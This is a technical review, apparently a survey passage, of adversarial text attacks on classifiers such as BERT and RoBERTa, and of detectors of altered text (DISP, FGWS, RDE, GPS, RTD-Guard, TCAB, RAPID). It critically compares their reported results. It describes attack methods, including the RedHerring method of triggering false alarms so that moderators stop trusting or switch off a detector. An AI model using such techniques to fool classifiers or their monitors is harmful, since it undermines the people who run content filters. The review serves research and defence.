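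Raina and Gales attribute this to the attacks' different candidate sets. Four attacks, run with their default constraints, each flipped the prediction on 61% to 85% of the correctly classified SST-2 test sentences, but at least one of the four succeeded on 96% to 98% of them, so a text that resists one attack is often vulnerable to another. Label propagation would have the same problem if the tester used labels collected with one attack's candidate sets to predict the effects of another's.

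### Training a generator on the classifier's own labels

Close neighbours with different labels are a problem for label propagation, but they can also be a source of training data. Researchers at Boston University and Amazon used them to train a generator of altered texts called SSAT, described by Le, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-supervised Adversarial Text Generation based on Seq2Seq models*. The target classifiers identify what a user wants from a voice assistant, such as playing music or rating a book. SSAT's training needs no hand-made flip labels:

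1. Run the target classifier on unlabelled requests and record its predictions, known as pseudo-labels.
2. Turn each request into a vector and find its nearest neighbours among requests with a different pseudo-label.
3. Keep the pairs that a second model, the paraphrase detector, judges to be equivalent.
4. Train T5, a language model that turns one text into another, to produce one member of a pair from the other.

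If two requests belong to the same class but receive different predictions, the classifier is wrong about at least one. To attack a new request, SSAT generates many variants and, among those that change the prediction and pass the paraphrase detector, returns the one most similar to the original. In one example, it changed "add this song to blues roots" to "add this tune to my blues playlist", and the classifier predicted playing music instead of adding to a playlist.

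The paraphrase detector learns from class labels. If the data also mark details such as names, two requests count as paraphrases when they have the same class and the same details. Otherwise, they only need the same class. This standard is looser than having the same meaning. For example, the researchers accept changing "rate this textbook a zero" to "give this textbook a three" because both requests ask to rate a book.

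They compared SSAT with DeepWordBug, BAE, TextBugger and TextFooler on German and French requests from a commercial assistant and on two public collections, SNIPS and MASSIVE. The table shows success rates before and after the paraphrase detector has removed unsuitable results:

| | German | French | SNIPS | MASSIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSAT, all results | 61.9% | 86.4% | 90.4% | 84.7% |
| Best rival, all results | 92.4% | 94.2% | 73.9% | 70.1% |
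| SSAT, paraphrases only | 46.7% | 45.1% | 12.0% | 84.1% |
| Best rival, paraphrases only | 27.6% | 30.5% | 65.7% | 69.5% |

Le, Le and colleagues state that SSAT outperforms its rivals under the paraphrase constraint, but on SNIPS, SSAT did far worse than TextFooler. The constraint also favours SSAT, which uses the same detector to filter its training pairs and choose its output. On MASSIVE, the detector accepted nearly all the successful results, including DeepWordBug's garbled spellings, so it may have been too lenient to test much. They acknowledge that T5 sometimes changes the meaning and that its variants may not resemble what customers would say.

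Adding SSAT's successful variants to the German classifier's training data raised its accuracy on altered test requests from about 15% to 85% and lowered its accuracy on ordinary requests by about one point. On MASSIVE, the gain was 25 points. The altered test requests came from the same generator as the extra training data, so these figures don't measure resistance to other attacks.

### Using unlabelled text to make predictions stable

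Virtual adversarial training also learns from unlabelled text, but its purpose is to make a classifier's predictions less sensitive to small changes. Ordinary adversarial training looks for a change that lowers the probability of the correct class, so it needs the class label. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, removed that requirement by comparing the classifier's output before and after the change. Their penalty for a text with embeddings s is

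KL[p(· | s) ‖ p(· | s + r)], where r is the change of length at most ε that makes this quantity largest.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For probabilities pₖ before the change and qₖ after it, it equals Σ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ). If a change lowered the toy sentence's positive probability from 0.646 to 0.525, the penalty would be 0.030, even though the prediction stayed positive. Computing the penalty doesn't require knowing the correct class.

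Finding the worst change exactly is impractical for a neural network. Miyato and colleagues instead add a small random vector to the embeddings, compute the gradient g of the divergence at that point, and set r = εg/‖g‖. They also rescale the embeddings to a standard size. Otherwise, training could shrink the penalty by making the embeddings so large that a change of length ε had little effect.

On IMDB, with 25,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled reviews, virtual adversarial training cut an LSTM's error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%. Random changes to the embeddings helped less, because they seldom affect the output much.

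These figures are for unaltered reviews, so we can learn little from them about how hard the classifier is to flip. The changed embeddings don't correspond to real words, and Miyato and colleagues state that they do not intend the method as a defence against an attacker. The method also preserves whatever the classifier predicts for an unlabelled text, including its mistakes. Label propagation assumes that neighbouring texts share a label, whereas virtual adversarial training trains the classifier to give them the same prediction. *READ* (Sharma, Kumar and Kumar, 2025) combines semi-supervised adversarial learning with text generated through reinforcement learning, again to improve a classifier that has few labelled examples rather than to find its flips.

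## Detecting altered text and locating the changed words

A detector must determine from the received text alone whether an attack altered it, whereas a tester who predicts flips has the original. A moderator may also want to know which words changed, but a detector may flag an altered text without locating them. Finding odd words doesn't prove that anyone altered the text, since ordinary writing contains them too.

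Detectors rely on traces that attacks tend to leave. A replacement is often rarer than the original word or fits the sentence badly. Most attacks also stop as soon as the prediction changes, so an altered text tends to lie close to the boundary between two classes, where another small edit can change the prediction back.

### Judging each word and restoring it

DISP, a system from Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*, starts with the individual words:

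1. BERT turns each token into a vector that reflects its context, and a logistic regression labels the token as changed or unchanged.
2. A second BERT model masks each token labelled as changed and uses the two tokens on either side to predict a word vector for the gap.
3. The word with the nearest vector fills the gap, and the target classifier labels the restored text.

The first model learns from texts with random character and word changes. The table shows how well it found changed tokens, with precision and recall calculated over tokens instead of texts. The examples are altered versions of "best" in "old-form moviemaking at its best".

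| Change | Example | SST-2 precision | SST-2 recall | IMDB precision | IMDB recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted letter | beast | 97% | 89% | 92% | 51% |
| Swapped letters | bets | 96% | 87% | 89% | 50% |
| Random word | aggrandize | 84% | 65% | 52% | 39% |
| One of the ten nearest words | way | 48% | 55% | 20% | 21% |

DISP was weakest when words were replaced with nearby words, the change most similar to a synonym attack. A spelling corrector found 94% of the inserted letters in IMDB, but only 4% of its corrections were to words that had been altered.

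On the altered SST-2 sentences, DISP raised BERT's accuracy from 63.5% to 80.8%, compared with 92.3% on unaltered text. Replacing every marked token with the original word would have raised accuracy to 84.3%, so missed words account for more of the remaining loss than poor restorations do. But a poor restoration can flip the prediction. In one positive sentence, DISP replaced a misspelling of "funny" with "silly", and the prediction became negative.

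### Editing the text and watching the score

*RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) describes two other detectors that edit the received text and measure the classifier's response. Let q(x) be the probability the classifier assigns, given a text x, to the class it predicted for the received text.

FGWS (frequency-guided word substitutions) replaces every word that was rare in the training data with a more frequent synonym. If x is the received text and x* the edited one, FGWS flags x when

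q(x) − q(x*) > γ, with γ = 0.05 in Rusert's tests.

Suppose "slight" and "pleasant" are rare and "thin" and "charming" are common. FGWS would then turn "the plot is slight but pleasant" back into "the plot is thin but charming". The probability of the negative class would fall from 0.525 to 0.354, and FGWS would flag the sentence. It would also flag the sentence if a reviewer had originally written "slight but pleasant".

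WDR (word-level differential reaction) removes one word at a time and records how the scores change. In the toy sentence, removing "slight" raises the sum from −0.1 to 0.9 and turns the prediction positive again. WDR sorts these changes by size and passes them to XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. XGBoost learns from altered and unaltered texts which patterns indicate an attack. Sorting lets XGBoost compare texts regardless of where in the text the changes occur, but its input no longer shows which word caused each change. WDR needs one query per word, while FGWS needs two in total.

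Rusert tested WDR and FGWS on equal numbers of original texts and texts altered by PWWS. On AG News, WDR was right for 92% to 94% of texts and FGWS for 89% to 92%. On the short Rotten Tomatoes reviews, FGWS was right for 82% to 84%, but WDR's accuracy ranged from 77% down to 56%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

FGWS depends on the replacement words being rare. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) tested it with a threshold that flagged 10% of unaltered texts. On IMDB with BERT as the target, FGWS detected 88% of the reviews altered by PWWS, but only 62% of those altered by BAE, which uses a language model to generate replacements.

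### Unusual positions inside the classifier

Yoo and colleagues proposed a detector of their own, RDE (robust density estimation), that learns what ordinary texts look like to the classifier. It takes the internal vector z that the classifier computes just before its final decision. For each class k, it fits a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution to the vectors of the training texts. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of a new text's density is

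−½ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

where μₖ is the average vector and Σₖ describes how the vectors spread around it. RDE flags texts whose density falls below a threshold. The vectors have 768 components, too many for a reliable estimate of the spread, so RDE first condenses them to 100. It also leaves out the most unusual training texts, which would distort the average.

RDE needs no altered texts for training, but it needs the classifier's internal vectors and training data. With false alarms again at 10%, it caught 88% to 99% of the altered texts on IMDB and AG News when BERT was the target. On SST-2, it caught only 48% to 66%. Yoo and colleagues suggest that SST-2's shorter sentences may be the reason.

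Another attack kept altering the text after the first flip, moving it further into the wrong class. This lowered RDE's AUC by about three points for BERT and five to six for RoBERTa. (AUC is the chance that a random altered text looks more suspicious than a random unaltered one.) FGWS did slightly better against the same attack, presumably because the attack changed more words. An attacker with full access could evade RDE altogether, though the resulting texts had more grammatical errors and strayed further from the original meaning.

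A simpler test of closeness to the boundary is to push every text in the same way. UAPAD, by Gao, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection*, uses a universal perturbation, a single vector δ that changes most predictions when added to the word embeddings. The researchers computed it with gradients on texts from an unrelated dataset, so UAPAD needs no training data from the target's task. It flags x if

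f(x) ≠ f(x + wδ), with w = 0.5.

With the smaller w, most ordinary texts stay on their side of the boundary. In the toy classifier, a push that adds 0.3 to the sum would flip "slight but pleasant" (−0.1) back to positive and leave the prediction for "thin but charming" (0.6) unchanged. It would also flag an unaltered borderline review, and it could never detect a negative review altered to look positive. In BERT, the effect of δ can vary from text to text, so the second problem may be less severe.

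Gao and colleagues measured detectors' accuracy first on successful attacks only, then with failed attempts included. UAPAD's accuracy fell from 94–96% to 86–92% on AG News and from 81–84% to 78–79% on IMDB. FGWS's fell from 74–78% to 59–64% on IMDB. Failed attempts are also altered texts, but they may lie further from the classifier's decision boundary. Most detector tests leave them out, although a deployed filter would receive many.

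Results for the same detector also differ greatly between studies. For TextFooler's attacks on BERT with AG News, FGWS had an F1 score of 85.7% in Yoo and colleagues' test but 59.6% in Gao and colleagues'. Comparisons within a study are therefore more informative than comparisons between studies.

### Saliency and the effect of masking

TextShield, from Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TextShield*, uses saliency, a gradient-based measure of each word's influence on the prediction. It computes saliency in four ways and gives each set of scores to its own LSTM. A final layer combines the four outputs into one decision. If the text seems altered, TextShield marks every word whose saliency R satisfies

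R > R_min + β (R_max − R_min)

and replaces it with its most frequent synonym. For any β below 1, this rule marks at least the most salient word. A false alarm can therefore cost an unaltered text the word that matters most to its classification.

TextShield's F1 scores ranged from 90% to 98% across three datasets and four attacks. Shen and colleagues list 86% to 96% for WDR, but they took those figures from the WDR paper instead of running WDR themselves. TextShield raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews altered by TextFooler from 28.0% to 86.5%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered reviews from 92.3% to 88.3%.

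*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, adds a second measurement, which is how far the classifier's representation of the text moves when a word disappears. The method has five steps:

1. Average the classifier's final-layer vectors for all the tokens into one vector e.
2. Rank the words by gradient size and keep the top K, normally 20. Since the correct class is unknown, the gradient comes from the loss for the predicted class.
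3. Mask one of these words, compute the new vector eₖ, and record the sensitivity sₖ = 1 − cos(e, eₖ). Repeat for each of the other words, one at a time.
4. Write down each word's sensitivity and gradient score in text order, with zeros for words outside the top K.
5. Give this sequence to a small two-way LSTM, which has learned from altered and unaltered texts to tell them apart.

With K = 20, this takes 21 forward passes and one backward pass, however long the text is. Using five words gave over 98% of the performance of using 50, so a tester can run far fewer passes. But GPS requires the classifier's gradients and internal vectors, and examples of altered texts for training.

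The tests used the IMDB, AG News and Yelp datasets, and the target models were RoBERTa and a related model, DeBERTa. Each combination of dataset, model and attack had 5,000 texts for training and validation and 1,000 for testing, and every altered text was a successful attack. The table gives accuracy averaged over the six combinations of dataset and model. The sharpness detector measures how steeply the loss can rise near a text.

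| | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS, words ranked by gradient | 83.2% | 89.4% | 92.9% |
| GPS, random words | 71.0% | 78.3% | 83.4% |
| TextShield | 81.0% | 86.1% | 85.4% |
| Sharpness detector | 85.1% | 87.0% | 84.9% |

The paper's claim of more than 85% accuracy is true of the overall average, 88.5%, but not of five of the six combinations with BERT-Attack. The lowest result was 75.5%, for DeBERTa on IMDB. The sharpness detector did better than GPS on BERT-Attack, and GPS had its largest lead on misspellings. TextShield's figures come from a reimplementation because its official code was unavailable.

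The average sensitivity was 0.028 for altered texts and 0.014 for unaltered ones. But the averages for random words were almost the same, at 0.026 and 0.013. Masking almost any word in an altered text seems to move its vector about twice as far, so the difference helps identify altered texts but not altered words. The paper states that changed words are more sensitive than naturally important ones, but these averages don't compare those two groups.

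### Does finding the changed words help detection?

Gradient ranking nevertheless improved GPS's accuracy by 10 to 12 points over random selection. To test whether it did so by finding the changed words, the GPS researchers scored each ranking by NDCG, which gives a changed word at rank r a credit of 1/log₂(r + 1) and divides the total by the highest total possible. If an attack changed two words and the ranking put them first and third, the credits would be 1 and 0.5. A perfect ranking would put them first and second, for credits of 1 and 0.63, so the score would be 1.5/1.63, or 0.92.

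They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and detection accuracy. They had 24 results for each attack, from three datasets, two models and four ranking methods.

| Results grouped by | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 0.655 |
| TextFooler | 0.517 |
| DeepWordBug | −0.103, not significant |
| AG News | 0.903 |
| Yelp | 0.723 |
| IMDB | 0.255, not significant |

The paper's main correlation for word-level attacks, 0.65, is for BERT-Attack alone. The correlation is weaker for TextFooler, and there is no sign of one for DeepWordBug, even though GPS detected DeepWordBug's changes best. On IMDB, GPS detected more than 92% of DeepWordBug's texts correctly even with random words, so it can recognise misspelled texts without finding the misspellings.

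The correlations also don't show that finding the words causes the better detection. They are across settings and ranking methods, not individual texts. The random version of GPS also gives every selected word an importance of 1, so the LSTM loses the gradient scores as well as the ranking. TextShield's results suggest that those scores are informative in themselves. A fairer control would mask random words but keep their real gradient scores.

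### Words that look out of place

An influential word in an unaltered review is often just the reviewer's verdict. RTD-Guard, a detector from Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, looks instead for words that don't fit their context. It uses part of ELECTRA, a language model whose training involves two networks. A generator replaces some of the tokens in ordinary text, typically 15%, with plausible alternatives, and a discriminator learns to tell which tokens are replacements. Word-replacement attacks make the same kind of edit, so RTD-Guard uses the discriminator without any further training:

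1. The discriminator estimates the probability that each token is a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities, which gives the text xᵐ.
3. It queries the target classifier with x and xᵐ.
4. It flags x if (q(x) − q(xᵐ))² > τ. The default τ of 0.09 corresponds to a change of 0.3 in the probability.

The detector needs only two queries and the classifier's probabilities, with no gradients or altered examples. Zhu and colleagues compared it with earlier detectors on texts that four attacks had altered to fool BERT. One of the earlier detectors, GradMask, masks the words with the largest gradients. The table shows the share of altered texts each detector caught at a 10% false-alarm rate, as a range across AG News, IMDB and Yelp. The times are for 2,444 AG News texts.

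| | Queries | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adj | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGWS | 2 | 82–85% | 88–91% | 62–65% | 64–80% | 78 s |
| RDE | 1, plus internal vectors | 96–97% | 84–90% | 90–93% | 92–99% | 64 s |
| WDR | one per word | 97–98% | 93–95% | 91–97% | 94–100% | 384 s |
| GradMask | 2, plus gradients | 95–99% | 91–95% | 91–97% | 96–100% | 168 s |
| RTD-Guard | 2 | 98–99% | 98% | 98–99% | 96–100% | 35 s |

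RTD-Guard's advantage is clearest on PWWS and BAE. Which words it selects seems to matter more than masking them, since deleting the suspicious tokens or replacing them using a language model worked almost as well. GradMask became less accurate when it masked more words, because it removed the words that carried the meaning in unaltered texts. RTD-Guard remained stable, probably because the oddest tokens in ordinary text are often names or rare terms that have little bearing on the class.

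The method would fail on the toy sentence. The classifier gives "the plot is slight but pleasant" a 0.525 probability of being negative, so masking would have to lower that probability below 0.225 or raise it above 0.825. Masking "slight" alone lowers it only to 0.289, and masking both changed words leaves it at 0.525 because their weights cancel out. Longer texts usually contain other evidence for the correct class. In one news item about an Olympic cyclist, masking five tokens changed the prediction from science and technology at 63% to sports at 98%.

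RTD-Guard may be weaker on short texts, which the tests didn't cover. Zhu and colleagues used Yoo and colleagues' benchmark but left out SST-2, where earlier detectors had struggled. The median SST-2 text has 16 words, so masking five tokens would remove up to a third of a typical sentence. Zhu and colleagues also left out character attacks, arguing that spelling checkers often catch them, and they acknowledge that the method needs a discriminator trained in the language of the text.

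They did not test GPS. Catching 98% of altered texts with 10% false alarms gives an accuracy of 94% on an equal mix of altered and unaltered texts, which is higher than GPS's averages for word-level attacks. But the studies used different target classifiers, so this comparison doesn't show which detector is better.

### Which words changed, and how?

Zhu and colleagues show the masked tokens in three examples but don't measure how often they match the changed words. In the cyclist example, the attack had changed 11 words and RTD-Guard masked only five. In another, two of the five masks fell on punctuation left over from a formatting code. With these masks, the classifier labeled both texts correctly again, so a detector can succeed by locating the changes only roughly, but a moderator who wants to reconstruct the original needs a more complete list.

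GPS's gradient ranking found a larger share of the changed words in lightly altered texts. On Yelp with RoBERTa as the target, the 20 top-ranked words included over 80% of the changed words when the attack had changed one to six. Picking 20 words at random from a typical Yelp review of about 150 would find only 13%. If an attack changed 40 words, though, the top 20 could contain at most half of them.

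Xie, Brophy and colleagues (2021), in *What Models Know About Their Attackers*, trained models to locate changes in texts from eleven attacks on sentiment and abuse classifiers. One locator classified each token as changed or unchanged from its BERT vector. The other learned to recognise altered texts from the target classifier's internal activity, then used LIME to score each token's contribution to that decision. It marked tokens as changed in descending order of score, stopping at the first token with no more than a tenth of the previous token's score.

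The F1 score, averaged over changed and unchanged tokens, was 74% for the BERT locator, 63% for the LIME locator and 53% for random guessing. The BERT locator tended to mark whole regions, such as all three words in "Hateful and dorky", even though "and" was unchanged. It also missed some accented letters, because BERT's tokenizer can turn "îs" back into "is" before the model processes it. The LIME locator marked fewer words and missed more of the changed ones.

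Xie and colleagues also tried to infer what kind of attack had produced a text. Their models were right 75% of the time about whether the attack edited characters or words, 78% about whether it used linguistic constraints, and 74% about whether it had white-box access, compared with 50% by chance.

These results are less informative than they look, because the categories overlap. Two of the three attacks without linguistic constraints, DeepWordBug and VIPER, are in the character group, whose only other member is HotFlip. A model could therefore answer the second question correctly for nine of the eleven attacks by labelling every word attack as constrained and every character attack as unconstrained. The white-box group contains only HotFlip and TextBugger, so a model could do well by recognising those two attacks without learning anything general about access. Knowing the type of attack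 could still help a defender choose a response, such as a spelling corrector for character edits.

### Triggering false alarms on purpose

Attackers can also target the detector. Rusert's RedHerring attack adds words to a text so that the detector reports an attack while the classifier still predicts the correct class. A moderator who checks the text then finds it correctly classified. After enough such alarms, the moderator may stop trusting the detector, or the operator may switch it off.

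Rusert tested RedHerring against WDR, FGWS and UAPAD on four datasets, with three target classifiers for each. Averaged by dataset, the detectors' accuracy fell by 20 to 71 points. FGWS lost the most, about 62 points overall, while WDR and UAPAD each lost about 39. In the worst case, on SST-2 with distilBERT as the target, FGWS labelled only 3% of the altered sentences as free of attack. The classifiers' accuracy rose by three to eight points on average.

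Whether these alarms are errors depends on the detector's purpose. RedHerring did alter the texts, so they are labeled as attacks, and a detector that flags them is correct by that label. Rusert counts the flags as mistakes because the classifier still classifies these texts correctly. Either way, a moderator has to spend time checking each alarm.

As an initial defence, Rusert proposes also checking the classifier's confidence, which requires no retraining. This partly restored detection accuracy, to as much as 80%. The check may help because many ordinary attacks stop just past the decision boundary, where confidence is low, while RedHerring can leave the classifier confident and correct. But an attack that continues until the wrong class has a high probability, as HotFlip did in some tests, might pass the check. A defender who adopts it would need to test the classifier and detector together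 against such attacks.

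## How labelled data affects detection accuracy

Some detectors learn from unaltered text alone, while others need attack labels, which record whether an attack altered each text. RAPID, the system in *The Best Defense is Attack* (Yang and Li, 2023), uses both attack labels and class labels to train one network to classify texts and detect altered ones. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) adds another kind of label, the name of the attack.

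| Detector | What it learns from | Class labels | Attack labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTD-Guard | nothing further; it uses part of ELECTRA as it is | no | no |
| UAPAD | unaltered text from an unrelated dataset | no | no |
| RDE | the target classifier's training text | yes | no |
| FGWS | word frequencies in that training text | no | only for tuning |
| DISP | text with random changes | no | yes, one per token |
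| WDR, TextShield, GPS | altered and unaltered text | no | yes |
| TCAB's detectors | altered and unaltered text | no | yes, plus attack names for naming |
| RAPID | altered and unaltered text | yes | yes |

An operator who wants to set a detector's false-alarm rate needs some unaltered text, even if the detector needs no attack labels. A detector can also depend on class labels indirectly. GPS, for example, learned only from successful attacks, which start from correctly classified texts, and identifying those texts requires class labels.

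Labelling texts as attacked needs no human judgement, because the program that alters a text can record that it did so. Generating the altered texts can still take a lot of computing time. Yoo and colleagues needed up to 44 hours, or about 32 seconds per review, to produce 5,000 altered IMDB reviews with the strict TF-adj attack. On SST-2, TF-adj flipped the prediction for only about 80 of 1,700 sentences, too few for their tests.

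### TCAB's 1.5 million attacks

TCAB, the Text Classification Attack Benchmark, is a public collection of altered texts for training and testing detectors. The researchers built it as follows:

1. Train BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on each of six datasets. Three are for sentiment (IMDB, SST-2 and tweets about climate change) and three for abuse (Wikipedia discussion pages, tweets selected with Hatebase's list of abusive terms, and Civil Comments, from news sites).
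2. Select test texts that the classifier gets right. For abuse, select only toxic comments, since an attacker is more likely to want abuse to pass a filter than to have harmless text blocked.
3. Run twelve attack programs from the TextAttack and OpenAttack libraries, with at most 500 queries per text. Two of the programs are versions of TextBugger, so there are eleven attacks.
4. Keep every altered text that changes the prediction.
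5. Add a random sample of unaltered texts and divide everything into training, validation and test sets. All versions of one original go into the same set, so a detector can't score well by remembering the original.

Asthana and colleagues report 1,504,607 successful attacks, but their counts for the separate attacks add up to about 1.54 million, the total in an earlier version. Success rates varied widely. DeepWordBug flipped the prediction for 99% of the Civil Comments texts, while FasterGenetic, a faster variant of GeneticAttack, flipped it for 11% of the IMDB reviews.

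Their detectors start from a BERT model trained further on the attack labels and add three groups of features:

- **Text:** length, punctuation, capital letters and unusual characters.
- **Language model:** how probable each token is in its context, and how predictable the whole text is.
- **Target classifier:** its output probabilities, internal activations and gradients, including the saliency of each token.

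A logistic regression or an ensemble of decision trees then makes the decision. The table shows accuracy on attacks against RoBERTa. The classes are balanced, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time for detection and about 8% of the time for naming the attack.

| Dataset | Detecting, BERT alone | Detecting, all features | Naming, BERT alone | Naming, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
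| Climate tweets | 91.1% | 91.8% | 77.5% | 80.4% |
| IMDB | 93.9% | 97.3% | 69.3% | 78.9% |
| SST-2 | 92.8% | 92.0% | 59.0% | 65.8% |
| Wikipedia | 88.2% | 92.8% | 46.2% | 56.7% |
| Hatebase | 90.2% | 93.3% | 58.2% | 64.0% |
| Civil Comments | 87.1% | 90.5% | 60.0% | 64.2% |

The detection accuracy reported for Wikipedia and Civil Comments may be too high. Every attacked comment was toxic, but fewer than 10% of all comments in these two datasets are. If the unaltered sample had the same mix, a detector could score well just by flagging toxic comments. That would help little on Hatebase, where 83% of the tweets are toxic, yet detection there was still 93.3% accurate.

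### Does more labelled data help?

The main results for TCAB, RAPID and GPS don't show how detection accuracy changes with the number of labelled examples, because each study trained its detectors on a single amount of data per setting. Comparing TCAB's datasets gives a rough idea. Detection was slightly more accurate on Hatebase, which supplied about 37,000 successful attacks, than on the climate tweets, which supplied about 563,000. The datasets differ in other ways, but at these sizes the number of labels doesn't seem to be the main limit on detection.

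Identifying which attack was used may require more examples. In the earlier version of the benchmark, Xie and colleagues trained detectors on attacks against two of the classifiers and tested them on attacks against the third. On Wikipedia, one of the two smallest collections, the tree ensemble correctly identified 54.6% to 56.5% of attacks with this training, compared with 50.5% to 52.2% when trained on attacks against the tested classifier itself. A likely reason is that attacks on two classifiers provide about twice as many examples. On IMDB, which had over three times as many attacks as Wikipedia, training on attacks against the other two classifiers instead lowered accuracy from 69–71% to 53–64%.

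The number of altered texts also overstates how varied the training data are. All twelve programs often succeeded on the same Civil Comments text, which adds twelve examples to the collection but only one original text. A useful learning curve would vary the number of originals and the number of attacks separately.

### Attacks, datasets and classifiers missing from training

Xie and colleagues also left attacks out of training. Their tree ensemble distinguished three unseen attacks from unaltered text with an average accuracy of 86%, compared with 91% when the training set included every attack. Accuracy was at least 95% for all three on Hatebase, but only 69% for one misspelling attack on IMDB and 66% for VIPER on Civil Comments.

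*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* compares how well three detectors transfer. The published table sets each detector's score on its training attack beside its score on a new one, which mixes the effect of training with the difficulty of the attack. The same F1 scores are more informative when grouped by the attack in the test:

| Attack in the test | Attack in training | GPS | TextShield | Sharpness |
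|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | TextFooler | 90.4% | 84.1% | 82.9% |
| TextFooler | BERT-Attack | 87.5% | 85.5% | 82.9% |
| TextFooler | DeepWordBug | 87.5% | 81.6% | 82.9% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT-Attack | 84.4% | 80.7% | 83.9% |
| BERT-Attack | TextFooler | 83.9% | 79.4% | 83.9% |
| BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | 64.9% | 72.9% | 83.9% |
| DeepWordBug | DeepWordBug | 94.3% | 83.1% | 83.5% |
| DeepWordBug | TextFooler | 91.5% | 79.9% | 83.6% |
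| DeepWordBug | BERT-Attack | 86.2% | 81.5% | 83.6% |

GPS usually lost less than three points when it was trained on one attack and tested on another, but it failed when trained on DeepWordBug and tested on BERT-Attack. Its F1 was 64.9%, below the 66.7% that flagging every text would give if half the test texts were altered. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* attributes the failure to DeepWordBug being the weakest of the three attacks. The difference between misspellings and real words can't fully explain it, because GPS transferred well from DeepWordBug to TextFooler, which also substitutes real words.

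The sharpness detector's score on each attack was the same whichever attack it was trained on. Training on Yelp and testing on IMDB, or the reverse, lowered its score by 13 to 15 points compared with training and testing on the same dataset, and changing the target classifier lowered it by six to eight. GPS lost less than three points in all four of these cases. However, Yelp and IMDB both consist of reviews labelled positive or negative, so a move to news or abusive comments could be harder.

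RAPID learned from both successful and failed attempts by PWWS, TextFooler and BAE. Yang and Li tested it on four attacks not used in training. The table gives the share of successful attacks that RAPID detected when BERT was the target. The Amazon dataset consists of product reviews labelled positive or negative.

| Attack | In training | AG News | Yahoo! | SST-2 | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
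| PWWS | yes | 90.1% | 87.3% | 94.0% | 97.3% |
| TextFooler | yes | 90.3% | 87.5% | 94.0% | 93.9% |
| BAE | yes | 57.6% | 82.5% | 79.0% | 80.6% |
| IGA | no | 76.7% | 82.7% | 89.3% | 92.3% |
| Particle swarm | no | 68.5% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 90.5% |
| DeepWordBug | no | 72.7% | 72.7% | 95.4% | 87.0% |
| CLARE | no | 62.8% | 64.9% | 62.5% | 60.4% |

The average detection rate was 86% for familiar attacks and 78% for unseen ones. CLARE accounts for much of the gap; without it, the average for unseen attacks was 83%. BAE, like CLARE, takes its candidates from a language model, and RAPID missed over 40% of BAE's changes on AG News even though it had trained on them. The paper's text gives detection rates of up to 98.67% on unseen attacks, but in its results table that figure is for repairing texts after detection.

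RAPID repairs a text by attacking it again. It runs PWWS three times to change the predicted class, then uses the prediction for the version most similar to the other two. Yang and Li report that this restored the correct class for 92% to nearly 100% of detected attacks. The highest figures, for SST-2 and Amazon, are less impressive because these datasets have only two classes, so any change from the wrong class gives the right one.

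### What attack labels add

In Yang and Li's tests on the three familiar attacks, RAPID had an average detection rate of 86%, compared with 53% for FGWS and 50% for RS&V, which replaces random words with synonyms and takes a vote among the results. But the tests didn't use a common false-alarm rate, and FGWS did much better in the RTD-Guard study. In that study, RTD-Guard matched or beat WDR, even though only WDR learned from attack labels. A detector therefore doesn't need attack labels to detect word replacements, although it does need them to learn the names of attacks.

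Accuracy also depends on how a detector uses its labels. Xie and colleagues gave BERT's standard vectors to a logistic regression, which classified an average of 79% of texts correctly for attacks on RoBERTa. Asthana and colleagues trained BERT itself on the attack labels, which raised the average to 91%. The three groups of additional features improved the first detector by 11 points but the second by only two, so BERT had probably learned much of the information in those features from the labels.

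Class labels for altered texts had a less consistent effect. Yang and Li trained RAPID with and without a penalty for misclassifying altered texts. The penalty improved detection in nine of 12 settings, by as much as 22 points for BAE on SST-2. It lowered detection in the other three, including a 26-point drop for BAE on AG News. The average gain was about two points. The penalty also changes the classifier under attack, so the two versions of RAPID faced different altered texts.

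### Attacks that changed the meaning

Asthana and colleagues had five people rate each of 5,581 altered texts from TCAB on a 1-to-5 scale of positivity or toxicity. They counted a text's label as preserved if the median rating fell on the same side of 3 as the original label. By this test, 67.6% of the texts kept their label. The share was about 81% on each abuse dataset but only 48% to 52% on the sentiment datasets.

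The writer of one film review was "nevertheless dissatisfied with the movie as a whole". BAE changed "dissatisfied" to "satisfied", and the classifier changed its prediction to positive, probably correctly. Abusive comments can remain abusive after such edits because they often contain several insults. When TextBugger changed "moron" to "moon" in a Wikipedia comment, the rest of the comment still called people fools. For two-class sentiment, a median of exactly 3 also counted as a lost label, so the lost labels include unclear texts as well as reversals.

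The attack label is correct in all these cases, because a program did alter the text. But a detector's accuracy on these labels doesn't show exactly how well it protects a classifier from errors. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the altered texts in a sentiment dataset where only half kept their class. Its detection rate for that half, the valid flips, could be anywhere from 80%, if it catches every invalid one, to 100%. If 81% kept their class, as in the abuse datasets, the range narrows to 88–100%.

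Results on TF-adj, an attack that preserves meaning better than TextFooler, give indirect evidence about which end of the range is more likely. In the RTD-Guard study, FGWS detected fewer of TF-adj's texts than of TextFooler's, while the other four detectors did about equally well on both. Invalid flips therefore seem to inflate some detectors' results more than others'.

### Why most alarms can be false

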